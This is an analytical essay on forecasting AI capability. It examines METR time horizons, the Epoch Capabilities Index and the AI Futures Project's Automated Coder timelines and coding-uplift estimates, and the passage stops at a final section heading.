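A score of 7 means that a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 means that it is as good as an average worker's, and 9 means that it is better. Mertens and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each pass mark. For a pass mark of 7, the curve is

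ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log10(T)

Here p is the probability that an answer passes and T is the human time in minutes. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. Each tenfold increase in task length lowers it by 0.27, which reduces a success rate of 60% to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08 instead, enough to reduce 60% to 34%. (METR's curves for single models are steeper still. A β of 0.86 corresponds to a fall of about 2 for each tenfold increase.)

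| Pass mark | Answers that pass | Change in log-odds when tasks are ten times longer | Task length at which half of answers pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60% | −0.27 | 100 hours |
| 8 | 50% | −0.26 | 2.6 hours |
| 9 | 27% | −0.21 | under a second |

The last column shows the equivalent of a 50% time horizon for all 41 models together, calculated from the fitted curves. Moving the pass mark by one point changes this horizon by a factor of almost 40, and at a pass mark of 9 the horizon is meaningless. The success threshold matters just as much. At a pass mark of 7, the horizon is 100 hours at 50% success and less than three seconds at 80%. A time horizon is a very poor summary of what a model can do when success hardly depends on task length.

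The horizon also gives a misleading impression of speed. Among the leading models in the study, the log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year, and the horizon doubled every 2.7 months. If success had fallen as steeply with task length as it does in METR's data, the same yearly improvement would have doubled the horizon every 9.5 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate at a fixed task length. On tasks of about an hour and a half, that rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

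### Why the workers' curve is so flat

The tasks in METR's suite that take only seconds don't explain the difference in slope. When Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope only changed from −1.08 to −0.99. Subject matter doesn't fully explain the difference either, because the slope for computing and mathematical occupations in their own study was −0.29, almost the same as for the whole study. They suspect that METR's tasks are different in kind, with more clearly defined solutions.

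Workers may also have misjudged how long the tasks take. Such errors mix short and long tasks together, which makes any real relation between length and success look weaker. Mertens and colleagues tested this by starting from a slope of −1.08 and adding random errors to the task lengths in their data. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, which they considered implausibly large.

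This test probably overestimates how large the errors must be to hide the relation, because it treats the reported lengths as correct before adding errors. If the reports already contain large errors, the true lengths must vary less than the reported ones, so smaller errors would be enough. The middle 80% of reported lengths run from 30 minutes to 25 hours. With that spread, a rough calculation suggests that a median error of about a factor of 2.4 would hide the relation. Barry's results imply a median error of about a factor of 2.0 for METR researchers' estimates. Errors of that size would flatten a true slope from about −0.5 to −0.27, which accounts for roughly half, on a logarithmic scale, of the fourfold difference from METR's data.

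Inconsistent ratings would flatten the curve further. If workers rejected a fifth of the good answers and accepted a fifth of the bad ones, any difference in success rates would shrink to 60% of its true size. Only one worker rated each example, so the data can't show how often two workers would have agreed. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted, so disagreements of this size are plausible.

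The format may also make long tasks look much easier for AI than they are. A 150-word description and a 700-word answer can hardly cover a project that takes a person several days, so workers may have reported how long the whole project normally takes but rated only a short written part of it.

### Forecasts at each pass mark

If the flat curve is right, forecasters shouldn't expect a date at which AI suddenly becomes able to do month-long tasks. Success rates would rise gradually on short and long tasks alike. Mertens and colleagues extended the trend on that assumption.

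| Pass mark | Projected success rate on most tasks by 2030 | Delay compared with a pass mark of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 88–97% | |
| 8 | 85–96% | about 8 months |
| 9 | 78–91% | 2 to 3 years |

The delays are calculated from the projected rates, on the assumption that the log-odds rise by 0.41 a year at every pass mark. The date is about the same whether AI has to match an average worker or only produce something usable, but much later if it has to do better than an average worker.

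The required success rate matters even more. At a pass mark of 7, the fitted trend reaches 90% success on 90-minute tasks in autumn 2028, 95% in mid-2030 and 99% in 2034. Mertens and colleagues expect nearly perfect success at the standard of an average worker by about 2035. They consider their projections an upper limit on the speed of progress, because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the same rate. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, so it can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since then.

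The projections also apply only to self-contained written tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

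## Which benchmarks enter composite capability indexes

Because METR's suite consists mainly of software tasks, some forecasters use a composite capability index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI launched in 2025. Combining benchmarks averages out faults that affect only a few of them, but not faults that most of them share, such as overrepresenting tasks that a program can grade.

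### How the ECI combines scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. It is a form of item-response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian used for METR's tasks, except that it treats each benchmark as a single item:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model's capability has to rise by about 35 points for its WeirdML score to go from 20% to 80%, but by only about 13 points for the same increase on ARC-AGI.

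The fitting procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the observed scores. It doesn't use release dates. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

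Epoch AI found that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. At the faster rate, an error of one point in every model's ECI shifts a forecast by about 26 days. Some estimates are less precise than that, such as the one for OpenAI's o1-mini, whose 90% interval runs from 133 to 138, a range equal to about four months of progress at that rate.

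ECI values mean little on their own, so a forecaster has to relate them to another measure. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to the rate METR measured directly.

### How a score ceiling affects the fit

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, but 10% of its items have wrong answer keys. Even a perfect model can then score only 90%. The table shows what happens if an evaluator ignores this 90% ceiling and infers capability from this benchmark alone.

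| True capability | Score without faulty items | Actual score | Inferred capability | Forecast late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 45% | 148 | 2 months |
| 160 | 73% | 66% | 157 | 3 months |
| 170 | 88% | 79% | 163 | 6 months |
| 180 | 95% | 86% | 168 | 10 months |

The error grows as models improve, so the estimated trend is both lower and flatter than the true one. When true capability rises from 170 to 180, the estimate rises by only 4.5 points.

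Other benchmarks limit the resulting error. If they correctly place five models at 140, 150, 160, 170 and 180, the fit can account for the faulty benchmark's low scores by treating it as a little harder and much less steep. A least-squares fit to the log-odds gives it a difficulty of 153 and a slope of 0.074, and it then underestimates the model at 180 by only 2.4 points. But the adjustment fails for much stronger models. A model with a capability of 200 would score 89% on the faulty benchmark, which implies a capability of only 182.

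When Epoch AI knows that a benchmark's highest possible score is below 100%, it rescales scores so that this maximum becomes 100%, according to its *Included benchmarks*. Reviewers found errors in 43% of the easier problems in the first version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, so a raw score of 50% on those problems becomes 88%. With a slope of 0.1, that correction corresponds to 20 points on the index, or 17 months of progress.

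Dividing a model's score by the benchmark's ceiling corrects for faulty items only if somebody has audited the benchmark and no model can pass those items. SWE-bench Verified doesn't meet the second condition, because Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, above the 83.6% ceiling that OpenAI's audit implies. The correction would raise its score to 112%.

New benchmarks can cause an error in the other direction. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because almost every model scores near zero and the data give little information about how capable a model must be to score 50%. The first model to do well on such a benchmark may therefore look too capable until other models do well on it too.

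### What the index contains

The ECI now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. The grouping below is approximate, since several benchmarks would fit in more than one row.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Examples | Usual grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, language and common sense | 17 | MMLU, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam | Answer key |
| Programming, machine learning and hacking | 12 | SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0, METR's time horizons | Test script |
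| Mathematics | 8 | FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 | Answer key |
| Puzzles, games and images | 8 | ARC-AGI, Chess Puzzles, GeoBench | Answer key or game result |
| Computer use, office work and research | 7 | OSWorld, GDPval, Remote Labor Index | Scripts, experts or AI models |
| Writing and argument | 2 | Lech Mazur Writing, LMCA | AI models or human ratings |
| Other | 5 | CadEval, CL-bench | Mixed |

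Mathematics and programming make up a third of the list, and a larger share of the tests that can still distinguish between leading models. Fourteen benchmarks, mostly older question sets, rely on developers' self-reported scores, and current models score close to the maximum on most of these. Without these 14, mathematics and programming account for 18 of the remaining 45.

Some benchmarks also influence the estimate of capability more than others. Near the middle of a benchmark's curve, a random error of five percentage points in a score changes the inferred capability by 2.5 points on WeirdML but only one point on ARC-AGI. If both benchmarks are equally noisy, the best estimate gives ARC-AGI about seven times as much weight as WeirdML.

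Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and considers how feasible they are to maintain. Scores must be between 0 and 1, which excludes rankings such as WebDev Arena, where people vote on which of two AI-built websites is better.

Even without a rule favouring them, automatic graders have an advantage because they are much faster. If an expert needed half an hour to grade each answer on a 200-item benchmark, grading all 264 models would take 26,400 hours, or about 13 years of one person's work. A script could do it in minutes. Benchmarks with human graders therefore tend to cover few models, and the index has to place the other models using automatically graded tests. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to receive an ECI, and developers and evaluators can get these most quickly from automatic tests.

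In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) describes LMCA as a conceptual reasoning dataset built from arguments that people have rated. A program can compare a model's judgements with those ratings, which makes it easy to test whether the model recognises a good argument. Testing whether it can write one still requires a judge for every new answer.

### How automatic grading could bias the trend

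The script that grades a benchmark task can also supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Developers can train on similar tasks with similar graders instead of the benchmark itself. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes benchmark tasks as nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning.

If this training had given every model since 2024 the same advantage on gradable tasks, it would raise the level of the index without changing its slope. But if developers put more computing power into such training every year, the advantage grows, and the index rises faster than ability at other tasks.

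Suppose a milestone lies 28 points above today's best model. At 14 points a year, AI reaches it in two years. But if the milestone depends on skills that no script can grade, and those skills are still improving at the earlier rate of 6 points a year, AI takes four years and eight months. A forecast based on the faster rate would be two years and eight months too early. The same bias would hardly matter for a milestone that consists mostly of writing code that passes tests.

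Part of the growth may also be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that horizon growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. The doubling time of 3.6 months in the latest reports shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

### Comparing rates of progress

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the results of earlier models and checked how well each predicted the results of later models, mainly over the following six months. On three of the measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several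 other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the exact rate is uncertain.

These three findings are not independent, because the mathematics index shares benchmarks with the ECI, and the ECI now includes METR's time horizons. All three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted, so Epoch AI cautioned against generalising from them.

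The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, even though a program grades WeirdML too. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their training on such conditions. If so, automatic grading speeds up progress only where developers use it to target their training. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from non-reasoning models and could have missed a change.

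METR's 2025 comparison across domains gives a broader picture, although its data end in the middle of that year.

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | not directly comparable | about 20 months |

Results on visual computer use are the best evidence here against a bias in the slope. Models were far worse at these tasks, but they improved at a similar rate and were only about two years behind. METR mentions that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures that one benchmark's developers examined, which suggests a specific weakness rather than a general lack of ability. But scripts can also grade computer use, so the comparison shows the effect of changing the subject rather than the grader. METR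 also had only one visual benchmark with overall scores, and had to assume how steeply success fell with task length.

By contrast, self-driving's time horizon took about five times as long to double as METR's software horizon did at the time. The slower pace could have many causes besides the difficulty of grading, since cars are expensive to test, errors can kill people, and the systems differ greatly from language models.

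METR could not tell whether the gap between benchmarks and real work was constant or growing. It noted that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that its benchmarks hardly cover. It also thought evaluators might choose domains where they expect progress soon, which would make progress look faster than it is in other domains.

More recent tests include work that depends on judgement. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. In its June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement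 and at anticipating an adversary.

These results show a gap between models' judgement and their programming ability. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues offers a little evidence about how fast judgement is improving. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". Judgement is therefore improving, but two verbal grades cannot show whether it is improving as fast as programming. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

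### What would count against the bias

If gradability did not affect the trend, progress on tasks that need human graders should have sped up after September 2024 about as much as progress on tasks with automatic graders. The evidence so far is mixed. On METR's original tasks, success rates rose by similar amounts in the messier and tidier groups, although a program graded both. In the study that used workers' ratings, the log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year, compared with about 1.0 on METR's tasks at a seven-month doubling time. Inconsistent ratings could explain part of that difference.

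The ECI in its present form cannot show whether one domain is improving faster than another. Epoch AI publishes separate versions for mathematics and software, but its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales them all to the general index.

The general index can also hide differences in how fast models improve on different benchmarks. Suppose ability on a human-graded benchmark rises by 6 points a year while the index rises by 14. The fit can still reproduce the benchmark's scores perfectly by reducing the benchmark's slope to 6/14 of its true value. The benchmark then appears to cover a wide range of difficulty, when in fact progress on it is slow. WeirdML's low slope of 0.08 could come from either a wide range of difficulty or slow progress.

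A better test would estimate a human-graded benchmark's slope and difficulty from models released before September 2024, then keep both fixed. If later models' scores matched the index's predictions, that would be strong evidence against the bias. With the rates above and a slope of 0.1, a model released two years later would be 16 points weaker than predicted and score 17% instead of 50%. Even a small benchmark could reveal a gap that large. The same people would have to grade old and new models' answers to the same tasks, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

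Until somebody does this, a forecaster has good reason to expect AI to do gradable work earlier than work that depends on judgement, but little basis for deciding whether the delay between them is growing.

### Whether points on a capability scale are equal

Comparing rates of progress only makes sense if a one-point increase always represents the same amount of improvement. Epoch AI writes that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

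One objection is that no existing scale of AI capability has this property. Benchmark scores can show which of two models is better, but the last 10% of a test may require much more ability than the first 10%, or much less. The ECI's S-curve is meant to solve this, but it is an assumption. Someone could stretch some parts of the capability scale and compress others without changing the order of the models. If each benchmark's curve were adjusted in the same way, the new scale would predict every score exactly as well as the old one. The scores alone therefore cannot determine the size of the steps on the scale.

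Time horizons have a natural unit, but it may be the wrong one for capability. If capability were proportional to the horizon, AI would have gained over four times as much in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as in its entire previous history. Using the logarithm of the horizon avoids this conclusion, but that choice needs a justification. Human completion times may grow exponentially as tasks get harder. Nguyen and Fithian have shown that multiplying human time by the same factor does not raise difficulty for AI by the same amount.

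Under this objection, the 2024 acceleration could have another explanation. Evaluators design benchmarks to separate the models of their day, and many newer benchmarks test multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models excel at. These benchmarks may have changed what the index measures just as reasoning models arrived. METR's suite also combines very short tasks with longer ones that need many steps, so the same change could have affected its trend too.

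A forecaster needs only a scale on which past progress has been regular enough to predict later results, even if the scale's steps aren't equal. Suppose the best model's ECI is 160, the milestone is 188 and the index rises by 14 points a year. A straight line reaches the milestone in two years. If every value x is relabelled as e^(x/20), the milestone is about four times today's value, which is growing at 70% a year. A straight line at today's speed then takes almost four and a half years, while an exponential curve still takes two. Changing the scale doesn't change the forecast if the forecaster changes the curve to match, and past data can show which combination has predicted well.

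The ECI's scale does reasonably well by this standard, because it produced two results that an arbitrary scale would be unlikely to produce together. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose in a nearly straight line over time, although they didn't use dates to fit the scale. Their capability scores also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, on models they hadn't used to fit the conversion from scores to time horizons.

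This reply is a good reason to extend a trend that has predicted well, but the trend may still have changed because the benchmarks changed. If half of the increase from 6 to 14 points a year came from the new benchmarks, true progress would be 10 points a year. A milestone 28 points away would then take 2.8 years instead of two, so the forecast date would be almost ten months too early.

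## The AI Futures Project's move away from time horizons

Since publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025, the AI Futures Project has tried to correct for the parts of a job that benchmarks leave out. It has added months to its forecasts and required longer time horizons than the job seemed to need. In August 2026 it gave most weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers.

### Adding months for the gaps

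One of the two methods in *AI 2027* started from the date when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic thought an AI with this score would still be far from a superhuman coder, because RE-Bench tasks take hours rather than months, involve little existing code, and come with a scoring program that the AI can run at any time. They arranged the missing abilities as a series of milestones, each harder than the last, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 rate lay between them. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates.

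| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Working 30 times faster and more cheaply | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
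| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Data on horizon growth and falling prices supported the first and sixth rows, which make up 25 of Lifland's 42.5 months. The other estimates were mostly guesswork. The third row matters most here because it corrects for the preference for gradable tasks. Lifland guessed that AI would lose one to 18 months of progress on RE-Bench if it could no longer make several attempts and keep the best. He multiplied this by two to ten because real work often gives much less feedback than that. He then kept only 10 to 50% of the result because an AI that could manage huge coding projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the three ranges into one of 0.8 to 45 months.

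Jurkovic also found in METR's data that the best success rate on messier tasks was 15 months behind that on tidier ones for tasks of under an hour, and seven months behind for longer tasks. He still settled on a median of three months, partly because he expected earlier milestones to close half the gap. FutureSearch's forecasters noted that AI agents ran RE-Bench's scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts ran it 3.4 times. METR's later comparison of automatic tests with maintainers' decisions implied a delay of about 11 months, which is within all three forecasters' ranges but much longer than Jurkovic's median.

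A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that this method has a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. The reply was that it had been clearer in advance that solving earlier benchmarks would be nowhere near enough. The last row of the table is an allowance for such gaps, but nobody can estimate the size of an unknown gap from data. FutureSearch's allowance was almost three times as large as Lifland's. *AI 2027* gives a median date of 2032 from FutureSearch's estimates and 2028 from Lifland's. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which discusses FutureSearch's forecast, says that working within any such framework makes it hard to consider every factor.

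The other method in *AI 2027* extended METR's trend and applied the correction to the horizon required for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought this would be an 80% horizon of about six months if the tasks were typical of real work and the best programmers set the human times. He raised it to ten years for METR's tasks and baseliners. That is 20 times as long, or 4.3 more doublings, which would take 19 months at his assumed doubling time of 4.5 months. His colleague Jurkovic required a horizon of only a month and a half, which the trend would reach more than two years earlier at that rate.

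### How the AI Futures Model dates an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 also sets a target horizon. To estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, a forecaster chooses the 80% horizon it would need, the present doubling time, and a growth factor, which is the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one. A factor of 1 gives ordinary exponential growth, while a factor of 0.9 makes each doubling take 10% less time than the last.

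The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that investment and research staff cannot keep growing at today's rates for long, so a trend based on release dates alone could be too fast. AI that helps with research would instead speed progress up. The model first works out how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then simulates when a company will have it.

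The effect of the growth factor is easiest to see without these complications. If the next doubling takes D months and the growth factor is g, then n doublings take

D × (1 − g^n)/(1 − g)

months. The table starts from the 80% horizon of about 70 minutes that METR's data imply for Claude Opus 4.6, with D set to four months. It counts 2,000 working hours as a year.

| Growth factor | One-year horizon | Three-year horizon | Infinite horizon |
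|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18 months | 19 months | 20 months |
| 0.9 | 27 months | 29 months | 40 months |
| 0.95 | 34 months | 37 months | 80 months |
| 1 | 43 months | 49 months | never |
| 1.05 | 55 months | 66 months | never |

If the factor is 1, lowering the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings and moves the forecast about six months earlier. If the factor is 0.9, the same change moves it only two months earlier, because the last doublings are much faster.

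METR pointed out that changing the growth factor alone can move the Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2050 in the full model. This range is wider than the one in the table partly because growth in computing power and staff later slows, which makes late doublings take even longer. The effect also depends on the model's other settings. The AI Futures Project reported that with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, assuming exponential growth delayed the milestone by five years, to 2034, and also assuming the faster doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030.

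Lifland argues for a factor below 1 because AI should eventually have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. AI may do worse on long tasks because it is bad at noticing its mistakes and changing course, but people are not perfect at this either. Once AI is better at it than people, its advantage should grow as tasks get longer, and no task would be too long for it. Lifland gave faster-than-exponential growth a probability of 45% in the original *AI 2027* model and now gives it 90%.

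Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, replied that the answer depends on the tasks. If people and AI can each do some tasks that the other can't, the horizon depends heavily on how many of each kind the suite contains. Lifland's argument also doesn't establish when growth speeds up or by how much. In December, Kokotajlo doubted that the acceleration since 2024 was the start of that speedup, because progress on other benchmarks had accelerated too. He thought the growth of reinforcement learning was a more likely cause.

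### Measurement errors in a curved trend

A growth factor below 1 makes errors in the level of the horizons matter less. If METR has overstated every horizon by a factor of two, AI needs one more doubling than forecast to reach the target. At a constant four months per doubling, the forecast is then four months early. With a growth factor of 0.9 and a target horizon of one year, the extra doubling comes last and takes only 1.3 months.

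Errors that affect only the newest models matter more if the forecaster estimates the growth factor from past horizons. Suppose horizons have doubled every four months for two years, but the latest measurement should be 20% higher. Measured horizons then double three times in the first year but only 2.7 times in the second, so each doubling seems to take about 3% longer than the one before. Raising the growth factor from 1 to 1.03 lengthens the forecast wait for a one-year horizon from 43 months to 50. If the same error affected every model equally, it would delay a purely exponential forecast by only one month.

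The AI Futures Project chose its growth factor mainly on theoretical grounds, so this calculation doesn't apply to it directly. But slow growth in 80% horizons did affect its forecast. With Lifland's median settings, its new model gave a date for a superhuman coder five years later than the horizon-based model from *AI 2027*. The project attributed 0.6 years of this difference to 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected. It noted that Claude Opus 4.5's good result did not count, because it was at 50% success rather than 80%.

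METR's fitted curves were probably too flat for recent models, and Barry found that reasonable alternatives raised those models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. A 100% increase is one doubling, which would take 5.5 months at the rate the AI Futures Project then assumed. METR's fit could therefore account for much of the 0.6-year delay.

The rest of the five years had little to do with benchmarks. About two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone, one from slower growth in computing power and staff, and one from including the computing power that experiments need. Part of the first change came from fixing a bug in the old model.

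### The April 2026 update

Three months later the dates moved earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave four main reasons:

- They switched to Time Horizon 1.1, METR's revised task suite.
- They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
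- They shortened the present doubling time from 5.5 months to four (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland).
- Kokotajlo lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The first reason is a change of instrument, the second is new evidence and the fourth is judgment. The third is a mixture, because METR's trend was steeper on the new suite than on the old one, the new models continued the fast growth seen since 2024, and the forecasters had analysed the older results further.

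Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say how much each change contributed, but the formula above gives a rough idea. The table again starts from 70 minutes.

| Kokotajlo's settings | Wait with a growth factor of 0.9 | Wait with a growth factor of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5-month doubling time, three-year horizon | 40 months | 68 months |
| Four-month doubling time, three-year horizon | 29 months | 49 months |
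| Four-month doubling time, one-year horizon | 27 months | 43 months |

The shorter doubling time has by far the larger effect in both columns. Lifland's forecast supports this, because his median moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's even though the update reports no change to his required horizon.

Some of the shift would therefore have happened even if no company had released a new model, because METR had changed its tasks. The shift may still be justified, since the new suite had more long tasks and should measure strong models better. But METR had estimated the lengths of most of those long tasks rather than measured them. If the estimates are too long, the switch replaced one error with another and made the forecast too early.

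Claude Opus 4.6's result also affected Kokotajlo's forecast in three ways. It raised the starting point, helped to shorten the doubling time and led him to lower the target. If the model was less capable than it appeared, all three changes would bias his forecast toward earlier dates.

### Coding uplift

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) why they no longer wanted to depend on time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree so strongly about the growth factor that their predictions can differ enormously. Kokotajlo had written the previous December that uplift would be a much better trend to extend "if only we had the data".

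Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the group's simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now U, an Automated Coder corresponds to U*, and uplift minus 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

D × log2((U* − 1)/(U − 1))

months. Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028.

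Uncertainty about the target affects the forecast less than it did with horizons. The group's full model puts the target at 32 instead of 20, which would delay the date by less than four months. In December, Kokotajlo had wondered whether an Automated Coder needed an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years, a difference of about ten doublings, or 41 months at four months per doubling.

The present value is much less certain. The table keeps Kokotajlo's doubling time and target.

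| Present uplift | Basis | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low figure from METR's uplift study | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | High figure from METR's uplift study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 | September 2027 |

The seemingly small increase in uplift from 1.04 to 1.2 multiplies uplift minus 1 by five and moves the forecast by almost a year. METR thought its own figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's figure is probably too high, because it comes from employees' own estimates, and an earlier METR study found that people systematically overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

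The AI Futures Project argues that such a bias matters less for the doubling time, since it cancels out unless it grows. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. But the first figure is a median from people chosen because they were among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean. Heavy users probably gain more from AI than their colleagues, so the first figure may be too high for the staff as a whole, which would make growth look too slow. Switching from a median to a geometric mean could bias the growth estimate in either direction.

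The group then lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the second survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which scored above the long-term trend for Anthropic's models on a capability index. This correction brings benchmark scores back into a measure meant to avoid them. Kokotajlo's final figure was five months because he gave weight to colleagues who felt that uplift was growing more slowly.

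Estimates of uplift also depend on which tasks people count. If AI makes half of an engineer's work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job gets only about 1.8 times faster. An engineer who thinks mainly of the tasks handed to AI would report a much larger number. A study that lets participants choose their tasks could overstate uplift in the same way.

A reader of the update raised the more basic objection that a company that dismissed all its programmers might get nothing done, however much AI had sped them up, so evidence that AI can work alone should count for more than any speed-up. If automated work takes no time, an uplift of 20 means that AI does 95% of the work. Whether the company could do without its programmers depends on the remaining 5%. The full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, which is plausible but can't be inferred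 from an uplift figure.

### Revenue and the agreement between methods

The August update added a third measure, the annual revenue of the leading AI company. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The group extends that relationship and guesses how much a company would earn when it first has an Automated Coder.

Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but capability is only one of its causes. The AI Futures Project mentions two others, profit margins and the share of computing power that companies use to serve customers. Readers of its blog added that competition could hold revenue down even as AI improved. That would make a forecast too late. They also said that some of the money came from pilot projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers, which would make a forecast too early. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several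 years, but the forecasters assumed that growth would slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At fivefold growth, revenue takes 17 months to increase tenfold, instead of 12.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the methods are not fully independent. The same people chose the inputs, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift estimates. Revenue also depends on the ECI, which contains METR's horizons and many of the same gradable tasks.

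| Forecaster | Median in April | Median in August | 80% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

These dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and they include adjustments for anything the model may have left out. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his dates later. He had done the same with the *AI 2027* model, replacing its median of December 2028 with 2030.

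The group also corrected an error in its own model, which had attributed the present rate of progress to people alone. AI was already helping, so effective compute was growing faster than the model calculated. The model therefore overestimated how much capability each increase added, which made its forecasts too early.

### METR's simpler model

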